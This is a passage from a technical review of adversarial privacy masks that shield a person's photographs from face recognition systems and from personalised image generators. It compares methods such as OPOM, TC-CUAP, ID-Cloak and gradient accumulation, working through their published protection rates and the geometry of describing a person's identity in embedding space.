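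Personal information can still help in the celebrity results. The convex-hull mask uses the same ten photographs as the simplest mask and reaches 59.2% with the ArcFace surrogate, nine points above the mask for everyone. Much of the simplest mask's shortfall may therefore come from how it uses the photographs. The comparison also slightly favors the mask for everyone, because its fitting photographs included some of every person in the test, up to ten each, though these were only about 0.2% of the total.

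Subtracting the success rate of a mask for everyone from that of a personal mask also doesn't show how much of the personal mask's effect is specific to the person. The two masks may succeed on different photographs, and the personal mask need not contain the pattern that works on everyone. A direct test would be to put one person's mask on another person's photographs. Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, state that each of their masks protects only photographs of the person it was made for. If that holds generally, a personal mask's effect is almost entirely specific to that person, even though a different pattern could protect many people.

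### Separating new photographs from new models

All the rates so far combine the effects of new photographs and new models. Zhong and Deng also measure individual universality separately, using the surrogate model as the target, but they report the results only as a plot, without giving the numbers. In the plot, their three ways of describing a person from several photographs all improve on the simplest mask, both on new photographs and on new models. This supports a ranking of the methods but doesn't give a rate that later papers could compare with their own.

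A rough estimate is possible from image-specific masks, which face the same unfamiliar models but need not work on any other photograph. *AdvCloak* compares the kinds of mask on Privacy-Commons with an ArcFace surrogate:

| Kind of mask | Method | Average top-1 protection, % |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | LowKey | 89.6 |
| Image-specific | FIM | 89.2 |
| Image-specific | AdvFaces | 88.1 |
| Person-specific | AdvCloak, convex hull | 79.8 |
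| Person-specific | AdvFaces+ | 73.4 |
| Person-specific | OPOM, convex hull | 71.2 |
| Person-specific | FI-UAP | 65.9 |
| For everyone | GAP | 27.6 |

FIM and FI-UAP are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same objective. FIM, which makes a separate mask for each photograph, fails in about 11% of the tests, while FI-UAP, which uses one shared mask, fails in about 34%. Giving every photograph its own mask therefore removes about two thirds of the shared mask's failures. The remaining third comes from the unfamiliar models and the limited size of the perturbation. Similarly, AdvFaces generates a pattern for each photograph, while AdvFaces+ averages the patterns from the person's fitting photographs into one and does 15 points worse.

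These differences estimate how much effectiveness is lost by reusing one pattern, provided the image-specific masks were also scaled to equal size. They don't measure individual universality alone, because a mask that is a compromise between ten photographs may also transfer less well to other models. They also don't separate the loss due to overfitting from the loss due to photographs requiring different masks.

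The two difficulties can also be separated by improving transfer between models alone. Zhong and Deng combined their convex-hull mask with two techniques that do this. One accumulates gradients over the optimisation steps so that the mask doesn't follow every local quirk of the surrogate. The other, DFANet, randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step, so the mask has to work on many slightly different networks. Together they raised the ArcFace-surrogate average from 76.5% to 83.5% on Privacy-Commons and from 59.2% to 67.5% on Privacy-Celebrities. The gap between the collections shrank only from 17 points to 16, so better transfer between models removed little of what makes celebrities harder to protect.

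Tests on commercial services can't separate the difficulty of new photographs from that of unfamiliar models. Zhong and Deng tested masks for 50 people, with five test photographs each, on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, and the masks significantly lowered average similarity to the same person. In 2025, *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* tested OPOM and two image-specific methods on Amazon and Face++. OPOM gave the weakest protection, and most scores for the three methods stayed above the services' match thresholds. The paper attributes the decline in protection since the original tests to updates to the services. Nobody outside the companies can run the masks on a surrogate that matches these models, so the failures are weak evidence of how the masks handle new photographs.

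### Masks from web photographs on a television series

Zhong and Deng also tested masks on video, where the faces probably differ more from the photographs used to fit the masks than they do in their two collections. They computed masks from web photographs of Benedict Cumberbatch and Martin Freeman, the lead actors of the television series *Sherlock*, and applied the masks to the actors' faces in the series. The web photographs could differ from the television frames in hairstyle, make-up, lighting and viewpoint.

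To measure protection, Zhong and Deng averaged the embeddings of ten other high-quality web photographs of each actor into a reference embedding. They computed the cosine similarity between this reference and the masked faces in the video, on six models that were not used to make the masks. Without a mask, the actors were easy to recognise. Similarity fell as they made the masks from more web photographs, and they judged that 15 gave good protection.

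A mask can carry over from publicity pictures to a drama filmed in different light, with the actor in costume. But fifteen photographs is more than the ten allowed in the main experiments, and the study covers only two people. It also reports the average similarity and its spread rather than identification against a gallery of strangers, so a low average doesn't mean that the actor would stay out of the search results.

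An average success rate is especially misleading for video, because someone who wants to identify an actor can try many frames and needs only one match. Suppose a mask hides the face in 95% of shots and failures are independent from one shot to the next. A clip with 20 different shots then has a 64% chance of including at least one that identifies the person. The real chance depends on which shots fail. A mask that fails only on profiles protects the actor in a clip without any, but may not in a long conversation filmed from the side.

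### Which photographs fail

Zhong and Deng examined failures by showing, for each of several people, some fitting photographs, some test photographs that the mask protected easily, and some on which it failed. They concluded that masks generalise to different test photographs "to some degree", but that protection "tends to break down" when a test photograph differs obviously from the fitting photographs, for example through a large pose, different illumination or occlusion. They list expression among the things that make individual universality difficult, but not among these examples of failure.

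The conclusion fits the explanation that gradients stop aligning when the face turns or the light moves. But the evidence for the conclusion is thin, because Zhong and Deng chose the examples as representative failures and did not count them. The examples don't show what share of failures involved a large pose, or how many photographs with large poses the mask protected. If profiles made up 15% of both the failures and the test photographs, they would fail at the same rate as other photographs, but a researcher could still fill a figure with failed profiles.

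No later paper appears to break down results for person-specific masks by pose, lighting, expression or occlusion. *AdvCloak* and *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* report averages over all test photographs. The second paper changes the brightness and contrast of whole pictures after masking, as a website or image editor might. These changes leave shadows in place, whereas a lamp on the other side of the face would move them before the software added the mask. Wang and colleagues say their pose-following mask helps most on extreme poses and expressions, but give only an overall figure.

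Wang and colleagues break their results down by person, for 20 celebrities. This can show whether a method fails for certain people, but not whether it fails on certain kinds of photograph. In their survey, Wei and colleagues find that research on hiding faces in general still needs standardised and comprehensive benchmarks. Researchers could build a benchmark for light and viewpoint from the laser-scanned heads of the earlier embedding study.

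### What an average conceals

A mask with an average protection rate of about 77% might protect every kind of photograph at that rate. It could also reach that average by protecting 90% of photographs that resemble the fitting photographs and only 25% of the rest, if four fifths of the test photographs were of the first kind. If half of a person's pictures were unlike the fitting photographs, for example because they showed the person in profile, in sunglasses or under stage lights, this second mask would protect only 57.5% of that person's pictures. These numbers are invented, but the published averages don't rule them out.

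An average can also hide a decline on difficult photographs. If a new method gains 3 points on ordinary frontal photographs, which make up 85% of a test set, and loses 10 points on the difficult ones that make up the rest, the overall rate still rises by about one point. A paper could then report better protection even though individual universality had worsened on the difficult photographs, where it was already weakest.

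Some tests also hide the problem by mixing photographs used to compute the mask with new ones. Chow and colleagues divided their celebrities' pictures into those used to compute the mask, those held out, and unmasked probes. For Bradley Cooper, 89 of the 114 masked pictures in the gallery were used to compute the mask, and only 25 were new. Wang and colleagues divide their pictures similarly. About three quarters of a person's pictures in their database were used to compute the mask, and their retrieval score counts both groups together. When the database pictures carry masks, such a score mostly reflects the pictures used to compute the mask. Zhong and Deng's main results don't have this problem, because they come only from new photographs.

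A breakdown by pose or lighting would also need each photograph's similarity without a mask and how much a mask fitted to that photograph alone lowers it, as the earlier example of the weakly recognised profile suggests. A researcher could then tell whether a low success rate on photographs with sunglasses, for example, was due to the fixed pattern or to photographs that no mask of that size could hide.

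## Describing a person's identity from a few photographs

FI-UAP, the simplest of Zhong and Deng's personal masks, pushes each masked photograph away from its own unmasked original. But the gallery picture that identifies someone is usually a different photograph of them, perhaps years older, and a mask can move a face far from its original without moving it far from that picture. OPOM instead uses the fitting photographs to estimate the region of embedding space that belongs to the person, and pushes every masked photograph away from the whole region.

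The embedding of the k-th unmasked fitting photograph is f_k, and the embedding of the i-th photograph with the mask on is p_i. Zhong and Deng compare five objectives that all maximise a sum of distances over the fitting photographs but differ in what p_i is moved away from.

| Objective | What p_i moves away from |
|---|---|
| FI-UAP | f_i, the photograph's own original |
| FI-UAP+ | every f_k, with the distances added up |
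| Class centre | the mean of all the f_k |
| Affine hull | the nearest point of the form w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, where the weights sum to 1 |
| Convex hull | the nearest point of the same form, where the weights also lie between 0 and 1 |

For two photographs, the affine hull is the line through their embeddings and the convex hull is the segment between them. For three, they are a plane and a triangle. Ten photographs normally give a nine-dimensional affine hull inside the 512-dimensional space, and the convex hull is a bounded region within it, with the ten embeddings as its corners. If the person supplies only one photograph, all five objectives are the same.

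OPOM computes the mask as follows:

1. Start from random noise within the budget.
2. Add the current mask to each fitting photograph and compute the embeddings p_i.
3. For each p_i, find the weights that give the nearest point of the hull, h_i. This is a convex optimisation problem with at most ten unknowns, so a standard solver finds the exact answer. For the class centre there is nothing to solve, because h_i is always the mean.
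4. Holding each h_i fixed, compute the gradient of the summed distances with respect to the mask's pixel values.
5. Move every mask value one step in the direction of its gradient's sign, clip it to the budget, and return to step 2.

The point h_i moves a little whenever the mask changes. We can ignore this in step 4 because h_i is the nearest point on the hull, so a small shift along the hull leaves the distance unchanged to first order.

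### An example with two photographs

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, and a person supplied two photographs with embeddings f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so they lie on the unit circle, 53 degrees apart. Adding the current mask to the first photograph changes its embedding to p = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from f₁, on the side away from f₂.

| Description of the person | Nearest point to p | Weights on f₁ and f₂ | Distance from p |
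|---|---|---|---|
| Affine hull | (1.2, −0.4) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.447 |
| Convex hull | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.632 |
| Class centre | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 |

FI-UAP measures the distance from p to f₁, which is also 0.632. If a different mask moved the first photograph exactly onto f₂, the distance from f₁ would be 0.894. FI-UAP would therefore rate this mask above the one that reached p, even though the masked face would perfectly match the person's other photograph. The masked face's distance from either hull would be zero. In 512 dimensions, a mask is unlikely to land on another photograph by accident, but it can easily move the face partly in directions in which the person's photographs already differ, and that movement counts as progress under FI-UAP.

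Zhong and Deng regard the affine hull, by contrast, as too loose. In the example, its nearest point to p is (1.2, −0.4), which has a length of 1.26. Every embedding has a length of 1, so no photograph could produce this point. Rescaling it to length 1 doesn't help much, because it then points 18 degrees below f₁, halfway to the masked face and outside the arc between the two real photographs. The affine hull here is a line with no ends, so its description of the person includes this stretch, which contains no photographs.

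The objective therefore leaves out some useful movement. The squared distance from f₁ to p is 0.4, of which 0.2 comes from movement along the line and 0.2 from movement at right angles to it. The squared distance to the affine hull includes only the movement at right angles. With ten photographs, the objective leaves out movement in all nine dimensions of the hull, even movement that takes the masked face away from every photograph the person supplied.

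Distance from the class centre can overstate a mask's protection, because the centre replaces all the photographs with one average point. If a recognition system accepts any match closer than 0.8, p looks safe at a distance of 1.0 from the centre, but it is only 0.632 from f₁, so the system would identify the person. The convex hull prevents this mistake because it contains every fitting photograph and their mean, so the distance to it never exceeds the distance to any of them. If a mask pushes p_i farther than the threshold t from the convex hull, p_i is also farther than t from every fitting photograph.

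The affine hull gives the same guarantee because it contains the convex hull, but it also requires the mask to move away from a lot of empty space. The example can't show how much this matters in practice, because p can only turn one way or the other on a circle, and all three descriptions turn it the same way. In 512 dimensions, the three descriptions can turn it in quite different directions.

### What the descriptions add in tests

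With an ArcFace surrogate and the same pixel limit, replacing FI-UAP with the convex hull raised the average top-1 protection rate from 71.1% to 76.5% on Privacy-Commons and from 51.3% to 59.2% on Privacy-Celebrities. This change removed just under a fifth of the failures in the first collection and about a sixth in the second. Part of the gain comes from better transfer to the six target models that were not used to make the masks.

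Zhong and Deng's results with the Softmax surrogate, reprinted in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, show how much each description contributes on Privacy-Commons:

| Objective | Average top-1 protection, % | Average top-5 protection, % |
|---|---|---|
| FI-UAP | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| Affine hull | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Class centre | 73.1 | 63.7 |
| Convex hull | 74.2 | 65.0 |

The affine hull hardly improves on FI-UAP, as expected if it is too loose. The class centre, which is a plain mean, gains 4.8 of the 5.9 points that separate FI-UAP from the convex hull. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the person's other photographs at all, and the shape of the region adds about one point. The convex hull beats the class centre on all six targets, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but the six tests share the same masks and so are not independent.

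FI-UAP+ also uses all the photographs, without describing a region, and Zhong and Deng found that it performed almost exactly as well as the class centre. Simple algebra accounts for this. If m is the mean of the n embeddings, then for any point p

(1/n) Σ‖p − f_k‖² = ‖p − m‖² + (1/n) Σ‖f_k − m‖².

In the example, the left side is (0.4 + 2.0)/2 = 1.2, and the right side is 1.0 + 0.2. The last term measures how widely the person's unmasked photographs spread, and no mask can change it. Increasing the average squared distance to all the photographs is therefore the same as increasing the squared distance to their mean. With unsquared distances, the two objectives weight the photographs slightly differently, so the results may differ slightly.

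Later work gives mixed evidence on whether the convex hull is worth using. Its advantage shrinks when a better optimiser fits the mask, and the class centre works at least as well in the mask generator of *AdvCloak*. Chow and colleagues went back to pushing the embedding of each masked photograph away from that of its own original. They measure the angle between the two embeddings and average it over several recognition models. Their method thus draws on a variety of models, but has no description of the person beyond the separate photographs.

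*Face image de-identification with class universal perturbations based on triplet constraints* (2024) gives the hull a larger role. Its method, TC-CUAP, first moves the person's embeddings away from the hull, without using a mask, to create artificial points outside the person's region. It then fits the mask with a triplet objective, which pushes each masked photograph away from the unmasked embeddings and pulls it towards the artificial points.

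TC-CUAP reached average top-1 rates of 80.0% on Privacy-Commons and 64.6% on Privacy-Celebrities, compared with OPOM's 76.5% and 59.2%. Part of the increase comes from a scaling step that is unrelated to identity. After fitting, the method sets every positive mask value to the upper limit and every negative one to the lower limit, which strengthens the mask without raising the maximum change. Without this step, the averages were 78.1% and about 62.5%, or about 1.6 and 3.3 points above OPOM.

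The paper also varied how it made the artificial points. The highest top-1 rate on any target was 90.6% with the convex hull, 86.0% with FI-UAP+, 85.6% with FI-UAP and 44.8% with random noise. On average, the convex hull's rate was 4.9% higher than FI-UAP+'s. This advantage is much bigger than the convex hull's advantage over the class centre in OPOM, even though the class centre and FI-UAP+ are nearly equivalent there. Possibly an error in the hull does more harm in TC-CUAP because the hull determines where the mask should move the face, but the paper doesn't test this.

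TC-CUAP is also faster than OPOM. It took 6.5 minutes to compute masks for 500 people (about 0.8 seconds each), while OPOM took 19.4 minutes (about 2.3 seconds each). Both are fast enough for a mask that someone computes once.

### Poses that none of the photographs shows

All these descriptions come from at most ten photographs, which may be very similar. For example, they may all show the person from the front, with the head turned no more than 15 degrees either way, while the search engine holds a photograph taken in profile.

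If some weighted sum of the embedding's 512 numbers gives the angle of the head, the convex hull can't reach the profile. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the ten embeddings, so its angle is the same weighted average of their angles and must lie between −15 and 15 degrees. More photographs in that range wouldn't extend the hull to 80 degrees. The same applies to lighting or anything else that the embedding encodes as a weighted sum.

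The affine hull can extend further because it allows negative weights. From one photograph at 0 degrees and another at 10, weights of −7 and 8 produce a point at 80 degrees. These weights also multiply every other difference between the two pictures by eight. If the person smiles slightly in the second photograph and not in the first, the new point represents a smile eight times as strong, along with eight times the difference in lighting and background. The hull may pass near the embedding of a real profile, but it also contains many points that don't resemble a photograph of anyone, and OPOM cannot distinguish between them.

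A better region would still solve only half the problem. In step 4 of the algorithm, the gradient for one photograph is

J(X_i + Δ)ᵀ(p_i − h_i) / ‖p_i − h_i‖,

where J, as before, records how the embedding responds to each pixel. The description of the person affects only h_i, the point that the masked face has to leave. J always comes from the fitting photographs, and a profile has a different J. Even a perfect map of the person's region would tell the algorithm where profiles lie in embedding space, but not which pixel changes would move one.

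A better h_i can still help on new photographs by steering the mask away from movement that only imitates another picture of the same person. It should help most when the new photograph is similar enough to the old ones that their pixel responses are also similar. Zhong and Deng's averages are compatible with this. The convex hull narrows the gap between ordinary people and celebrities only from 19.8 points to 17.3. If that gap exists mainly because the celebrities' photographs vary more, the hull removes little of the difficulty this variety causes.

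A direct test would fit masks with each objective on frontal photographs only, then compare them on frontal and turned faces of the same people, with the surrogate as the target model. Nobody appears to have published such a test. If the convex hull's advantage over FI-UAP disappeared on turned faces, that would confirm that the hull covers only mixtures of the poses supplied.

### Pulling the face towards another identity

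A mask-maker can avoid estimating the person's region by choosing a destination instead. A targeted mask minimises the distance from each masked photograph to y, the embedding of some other identity:

minimise Σ D( f(X_i + Δ), y ), subject to ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used targets for image-specific masks. It reports protection success above 95% against several recognition models, in tests where the people to be identified might not be in the training data. Each mask has to work on only one photograph, so the figure doesn't show how well a fixed pattern would work on new ones.

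Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to person-specific masks in *Tailor-made Face Privacy Protection via Class-wise Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. The slides *Vision Access Control In Facial Identity Protection* describe their method as one perturbation per user, which hides the user's identity from machines and links it to a predefined identity. The method therefore models identity as a chosen target, which is the same for all of the user's photographs. Like OPOM, it needs several photographs of the user to compute the mask.

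It is hard to predict whether using a target makes a mask carry over better to new photographs. Both a target and the class centre give every photograph the same goal, so a shared goal is no reason to prefer the target. If the objective uses cosine similarity, using the class centre lowers each photograph's similarity to the mean m, while using a target raises its similarity to y. Both methods use one fixed direction in embedding space, and neither changes J.

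The two directions differ in how directly they reduce the face's similarity to m. Embeddings of strangers tend to lie at about right angles to one another, so most possible targets are roughly at right angles to m. Moving towards such a target reduces the similarity only indirectly, by turning the embedding. Moving towards a target on the far side of the sphere, with a negative similarity to m, reduces it more directly. This is probably why FaceCloak, the system in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, searches a gallery for the face farthest from the user's photograph and pulls the masked pictures towards it. It also pushes them away from the nearest face in the gallery.

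The worked example shows how a mask aimed at a target can fail. Let the target's embedding y be (0, −1), and suppose the target's photograph is in the gallery. The masked embedding p = (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of 0.6 to y and 0.8 to f₁, so the system still identifies the wearer. If the mask moves p to (0.6, −0.8), the two similarities swap and the target ranks first. The mask therefore has to move the embedding more than halfway from f₁ to y. If it moves the embedding of a new photograph less than halfway, the wearer is still a better match than the target. If the target isn't in the gallery, even an embedding past the halfway point may match f₁ best, unless someone else in the gallery is closer.

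FaceCloak's synthetic pictures and larger budget also affect its protection rates, so the rates alone don't show how much the target contributes. Measuring that would require fitting the class-centre objective and a targeted objective to the same photographs with the same budget, then testing both on new photographs with the surrogate as the target model.

Using a predefined identity as the target gives the designer some control over false matches. The target can be, for example, an artificial face that belongs to nobody. A real person's face would be a bad choice, since every successful mask would point a search towards that person.

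### Modelling a person for image generators

*ID-Cloak* (Teng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a different threat. Anyone can use a technique called DreamBooth to further train a text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, on a few photographs of a person and then generate pictures of that person in new scenes. ID-Cloak computes one pattern that the person adds to all their photographs, so that a model trained on them produces poor or unrecognisable faces.

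Teng and colleagues first train Stable Diffusion on four photographs of a person, using the description "a photo of V* person", where V* is an invented word that comes to stand for that person. The model's text encoder turns the description into a text embedding, the set of numbers that guides image generation. They then make one copy of this embedding for each photograph and adjust each copy until it best describes its own photograph, including the pose, light and background. They represent the person as a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with the mean and standard deviation of the four adjusted embeddings.

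A Gaussian allows points somewhat outside the range of the four photographs but makes distant ones very unlikely, so it avoids both the sharp boundary of a convex hull and the unlimited extent of an affine hull. However, four photographs are very few for estimating a spread, and if all four show a frontal face, the fitted distribution can't reflect how much this person's pictures vary with pose.

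The more important difference from OPOM is that the model can turn any point of the distribution into a picture. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, predicting at each step what part of the picture is noise. At every iteration, ID-Cloak draws a point from the Gaussian, uses the personalised model to generate a partly finished picture from it, estimates the clean image and adds the mask. It then changes the mask to increase the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the mask. The mask is therefore fitted to new pictures of the person at each iteration, and the gradients also come from those pictures. OPOM can't get a new J from a point in its convex hull, because the point has no corresponding picture.

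Teng and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from each of two public collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They computed each person's mask from four photographs and added it to eight others of the same person. They then used DreamBooth to train a model on those eight and generated 30 pictures for each of three text descriptions. For comparison, they adapted three earlier protection methods to produce one shared mask per person. All the methods could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, twice the limit used in OPOM.

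On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 21.0% of the pictures generated after ID-Cloak, averaged over the three descriptions, compared with 4.2% for the best of the adapted methods. When it found one, the average ArcFace similarity to the real person was 0.364 for ID-Cloak and 0.456 for the best competitor. ID-Cloak's advantage was smaller on CelebA-HQ, where the detector found no face in 6.4% of pictures, compared with 2.7% for the best competitor, and the similarities were 0.393 and 0.415. For the plainest description, "a photo of" the person, all three adapted methods gave a lower similarity than ID-Cloak on CelebA-HQ. The comparison ranks the methods, but it has no row for unprotected photographs, so it doesn't show how much any of them lowers the similarity.

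These scores measure protection on pictures that weren't used to compute the mask, so the experiment is relevant to how an identity model generalises. They aren't protection success rates, and they can't predict how well a mask would work against a search engine, which doesn't train on the masked photographs.

The most useful result for that question comes from Teng and colleagues, who removed parts of the method and compared the resulting versions. The figures are averages on VGGFace2. A good mask gives low similarity and a high share of undetected faces.

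| Version | Similarity to the person | No face detected, % |
|---|---|---|
| One mask fitted directly to the four photographs | 0.468 | 3.5 |
| New objective, person represented by a single point | 0.364 | 18.6 |
| New objective, person represented by a Gaussian | 0.364 | 21.0 |

In Teng and colleagues' results, nearly all the improvement came with the new objective, which fits the mask to generated pictures. The Gaussian then added 2.4 points to the share of undetected faces without changing the similarity. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a single point lacks diversity and tends to overfit. The single point already allows some variety, because a diffusion model produces different pictures from the same description when it starts from different noise. As with the class centre and the convex hull in OPOM, a richer description of the person added much less than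 the step before it.

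## Optimising one mask over several photographs

OPOM sums the gradients of all the fitting photographs before each update to the mask. An alternative is to update the mask after each photograph. Liu and colleagues argued in January 2024 that masks made either way carry over poorly, for different reasons, and proposed a procedure that combines the two.

### Sharp and flat optima

The fitting procedure adjusts the mask to increase the average distance it puts between the fitting photographs and the person's region. An optimum is sharp if a small change to the mask reduces this distance a lot, and flat if it reduces it only a little. The best mask for a new photograph is slightly different, so the fitted mask is no longer exactly optimal. If the shift is small, the fitted mask loses about ½cs² of distance compared with the best mask for that photograph, where s is how far the optimum has moved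 and c is the curvature of the distance around it.

Suppose one mask reaches a distance of 1.10 at a peak with curvature 0.8, and another reaches 1.00 at a peak with curvature 0.1. If a new photograph shifts both peaks by 1, the first mask drops to 0.70 and the second to 0.95, so the second protects the new photograph better even though it scored lower during fitting.

The link between sharp optima and averaging comes from research on training neural networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) varied the batch size, the number of examples whose gradients go into one training step. Networks trained with large batches tended to end in sharp optima and did worse on new data, while small batches consistently led to flat optima. They attribute this to the noise in gradients estimated from small batches, which pushes the network out of narrow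 optima. Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to masks. Every OPOM step uses all the fitting photographs, so its gradient has no sampling noise.

This explanation is disputed even for neural networks. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that large batches do worse because they allow fewer updates, and that the gap disappears when the number of updates is adjusted. OPOM takes only 16 steps, so it may stop before it reaches any kind of optimum.

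The analogy also has a limit that is specific to masks. A network's weights and its training images are separate things, but a mask and a photograph enter the recognition model as a sum. For any small change δ,

f(X + (Δ + δ)) = f((X + δ) + Δ),

so moving the mask by δ has the same effect on the embedding as changing the photograph by δ. A flat optimum therefore protects photographs whose pixel values differ from the fitting photographs by a few levels. A turned head changes many pixels by far more than that. Flatness might still help with turned heads, if flat optima tend to rely on features that all the person's photographs share, but this doesn't follow from the definition.

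### What is lost by updating on one photograph at a time

Updating the mask on one photograph at a time brings the noise back. Liu and colleagues report that OPOM protects poorly when fitted this way, and they attribute this to the sign step, which moves every mask value by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. Their example uses the gradients of two photographs at four pixel values. A positive entry means that raising the value moves the masked face away from the person.

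| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on photograph A | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Gradient on photograph B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Mask after a sign step on A and another on B | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Sum of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Mask after one sign step on the sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Raising value 1 would greatly increase the distance of photograph B and barely reduce that of photograph A, but the two separate steps cancel there, as they do at value 4. Adding the gradients before taking signs keeps the large entries at both values. To first order, the two separate steps increase the distances of A and B by a total of 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.00. The single step on the sum increases them by 0.99 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.98 = 2.47.

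Real gradients will rarely be this lopsided, and the example ignores how the step on A changes the gradient on B. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with universal masks on ordinary image classifiers. Small batches, whose gradients agree poorly, also required many more sign steps. As batch size increased, the share of images fooled first rose and then fell.

### Gradient accumulation

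Liu and colleagues' remedy for face masks, gradient accumulation, takes noisy steps on single photographs but doesn't let them change the mask directly:

1. Make a working copy of the current mask and set a running total to zero.
2. Pick a fitting photograph at random, add the working copy to it, and compute the gradient of its distance from the person's region.
3. Add this gradient to the running total with its full values. Then move the working copy one sign step along the gradient and clip it to the budget.
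4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Discard the working copy. Move the real mask one step in the direction of the signs of the running total, clip it, and return to step 1.

The working copy still suffers from cancelled signs, but only its gradients survive, and these keep their sizes.

Protection almost stopped improving once the number of inner steps reached four times the number of photographs. For ten photographs, that means 40 inner steps per outer step, or 640 gradients over 16 outer steps, compared with 160 for OPOM. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the two procedures with equal numbers of gradient computations, and accumulation still gave better protection. They show this result only as a plot and only for the convex hull.

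The example with cancelled signs explains only why accumulation beats updating on one photograph at a time. It doesn't explain why accumulation beats OPOM, because OPOM also adds up its gradients before taking signs. The 2023 work on image classifiers tested the first comparison directly, with a version in which the working copy became the new mask instead of being discarded. With the same number of gradient computations, that version fooled markedly fewer images.

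Unlike OPOM, accumulation adds noise by choosing photographs at random and uses gradients computed further ahead. A mask value needs 16 steps to cross the whole budget from −8 to 8, so 40 inner steps can turn the working copy into a nearly finished mask. Even the first change to the real mask then uses gradients from a late stage of fitting. Since gradients change as a mask grows, looking ahead may help as much as escaping from sharp optima. Running the inner steps on all ten photographs at once would separate the two effects, because it would remove the noise and keep the look-ahead. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

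### The shrinking advantage of the convex hull

Liu and colleagues also combined accumulation with momentum and DFANet, the two techniques that Zhong and Deng had used to improve transfer between models. Momentum keeps a running sum of the gradients from earlier steps:

g_new = μ g_old + ∇ / ‖∇‖.

Here ∇ is the current gradient, scaled to length 1, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Zhong and Deng use the usual μ = 1, so old gradients don't fade, and one unusual gradient rarely reverses the direction in which a mask value is moving. Momentum uses gradients from steps the mask has already taken, whereas accumulation uses gradients from trial steps.

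*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) introduced DFANet, which sets randomly chosen outputs of the surrogate's convolutional layers to zero at every step. This has an effect similar to fitting the mask on several surrogates.

The table gives average top-1 protection rates on Privacy-Commons, in percent, for masks computed on an ArcFace surrogate.

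| Fitting procedure | FI-UAP | Convex hull | Lead of the hull, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign steps | 71.1 | 76.5 | 5.4 |
| Accumulation | 81.5 | 82.6 | 1.1 |
| Momentum and DFANet | 82.1 | 83.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 90.6 | 90.9 | 0.3 |

FI-UAP with accumulation beats the convex hull with ordinary steps by 5 points. The hull's lead shrinks with the other surrogates too, from 6.6 points to 0.7 with CosFace and from 5.9 to zero with Softmax. With the ArcFace surrogate, the hull removes 19% of FI-UAP's failures when both use ordinary steps but only 3% when both use all three techniques, so its lead doesn't shrink merely because the rates are approaching 100%.

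Better fitting also changes the ranking of the other identity descriptions. The affine hull hardly improved on FI-UAP with ordinary steps. When the mask is fitted with momentum and DFANet, the affine hull, the class centre and the convex hull all average between 83.4% and 83.5% on Privacy-Commons with the ArcFace surrogate, so the affine hull's earlier weakness must depend partly on how the mask was fitted.

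The convex hull keeps more of its advantage on Privacy-Celebrities. Averaged over the six targets, its lead there falls from 7.8 points to 3.8 when Zhong and Deng add momentum and DFANet. A good description of the person may matter more when the photographs vary more. Liu and colleagues tested accumulation only on Privacy-Commons, so it is unclear whether accumulation would eliminate the remaining lead.

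The overlap may occur because all these methods make the gradients more varied. Zhong and Deng expected that comparing different photographs of a person would do this and so improve transfer. Accumulation does it by using many trial masks, and DFANet by using many altered networks. Once the gradients are varied enough, the convex hull may add little more.

### Better on new photographs or on new models?

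Accumulation could have raised these averages by improving individual universality, transferability or both. It is unclear which, because every test used new photographs and an unfamiliar model together, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat Zhong and Deng's separate measurements of the two properties.

Splitting the target models by whether they differ from the surrogates in training objective or in architecture gives a weak hint. These are the convex hull's average top-1 rates in each group, in percent, again with the ArcFace surrogate on Privacy-Commons:

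| Fitting procedure | Targets with other training objectives | Targets with other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign steps | 82.0 | 71.0 |
| Accumulation | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Momentum and DFANet | 87.0 | 79.9 |

Accumulation does as well as momentum and DFANet on the more familiar models, but about 2 points worse on the less familiar ones. It also compares better on the more familiar models when the surrogate is CosFace or Softmax. This would make sense if accumulation's gain came more from new photographs and less from new models. But even the more familiar models are not the surrogate, so we can't tell from the table whether this is true.

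Work on image classifiers does include tests on the surrogate itself. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reran the 2023 method on five networks. The table gives the percentage of unseen images on which a mask fooled the network used to compute it, averaged over the five networks.

| Fitting images | Ordinary sign steps | The 2023 aggregation method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
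|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.4 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| 10,000 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |

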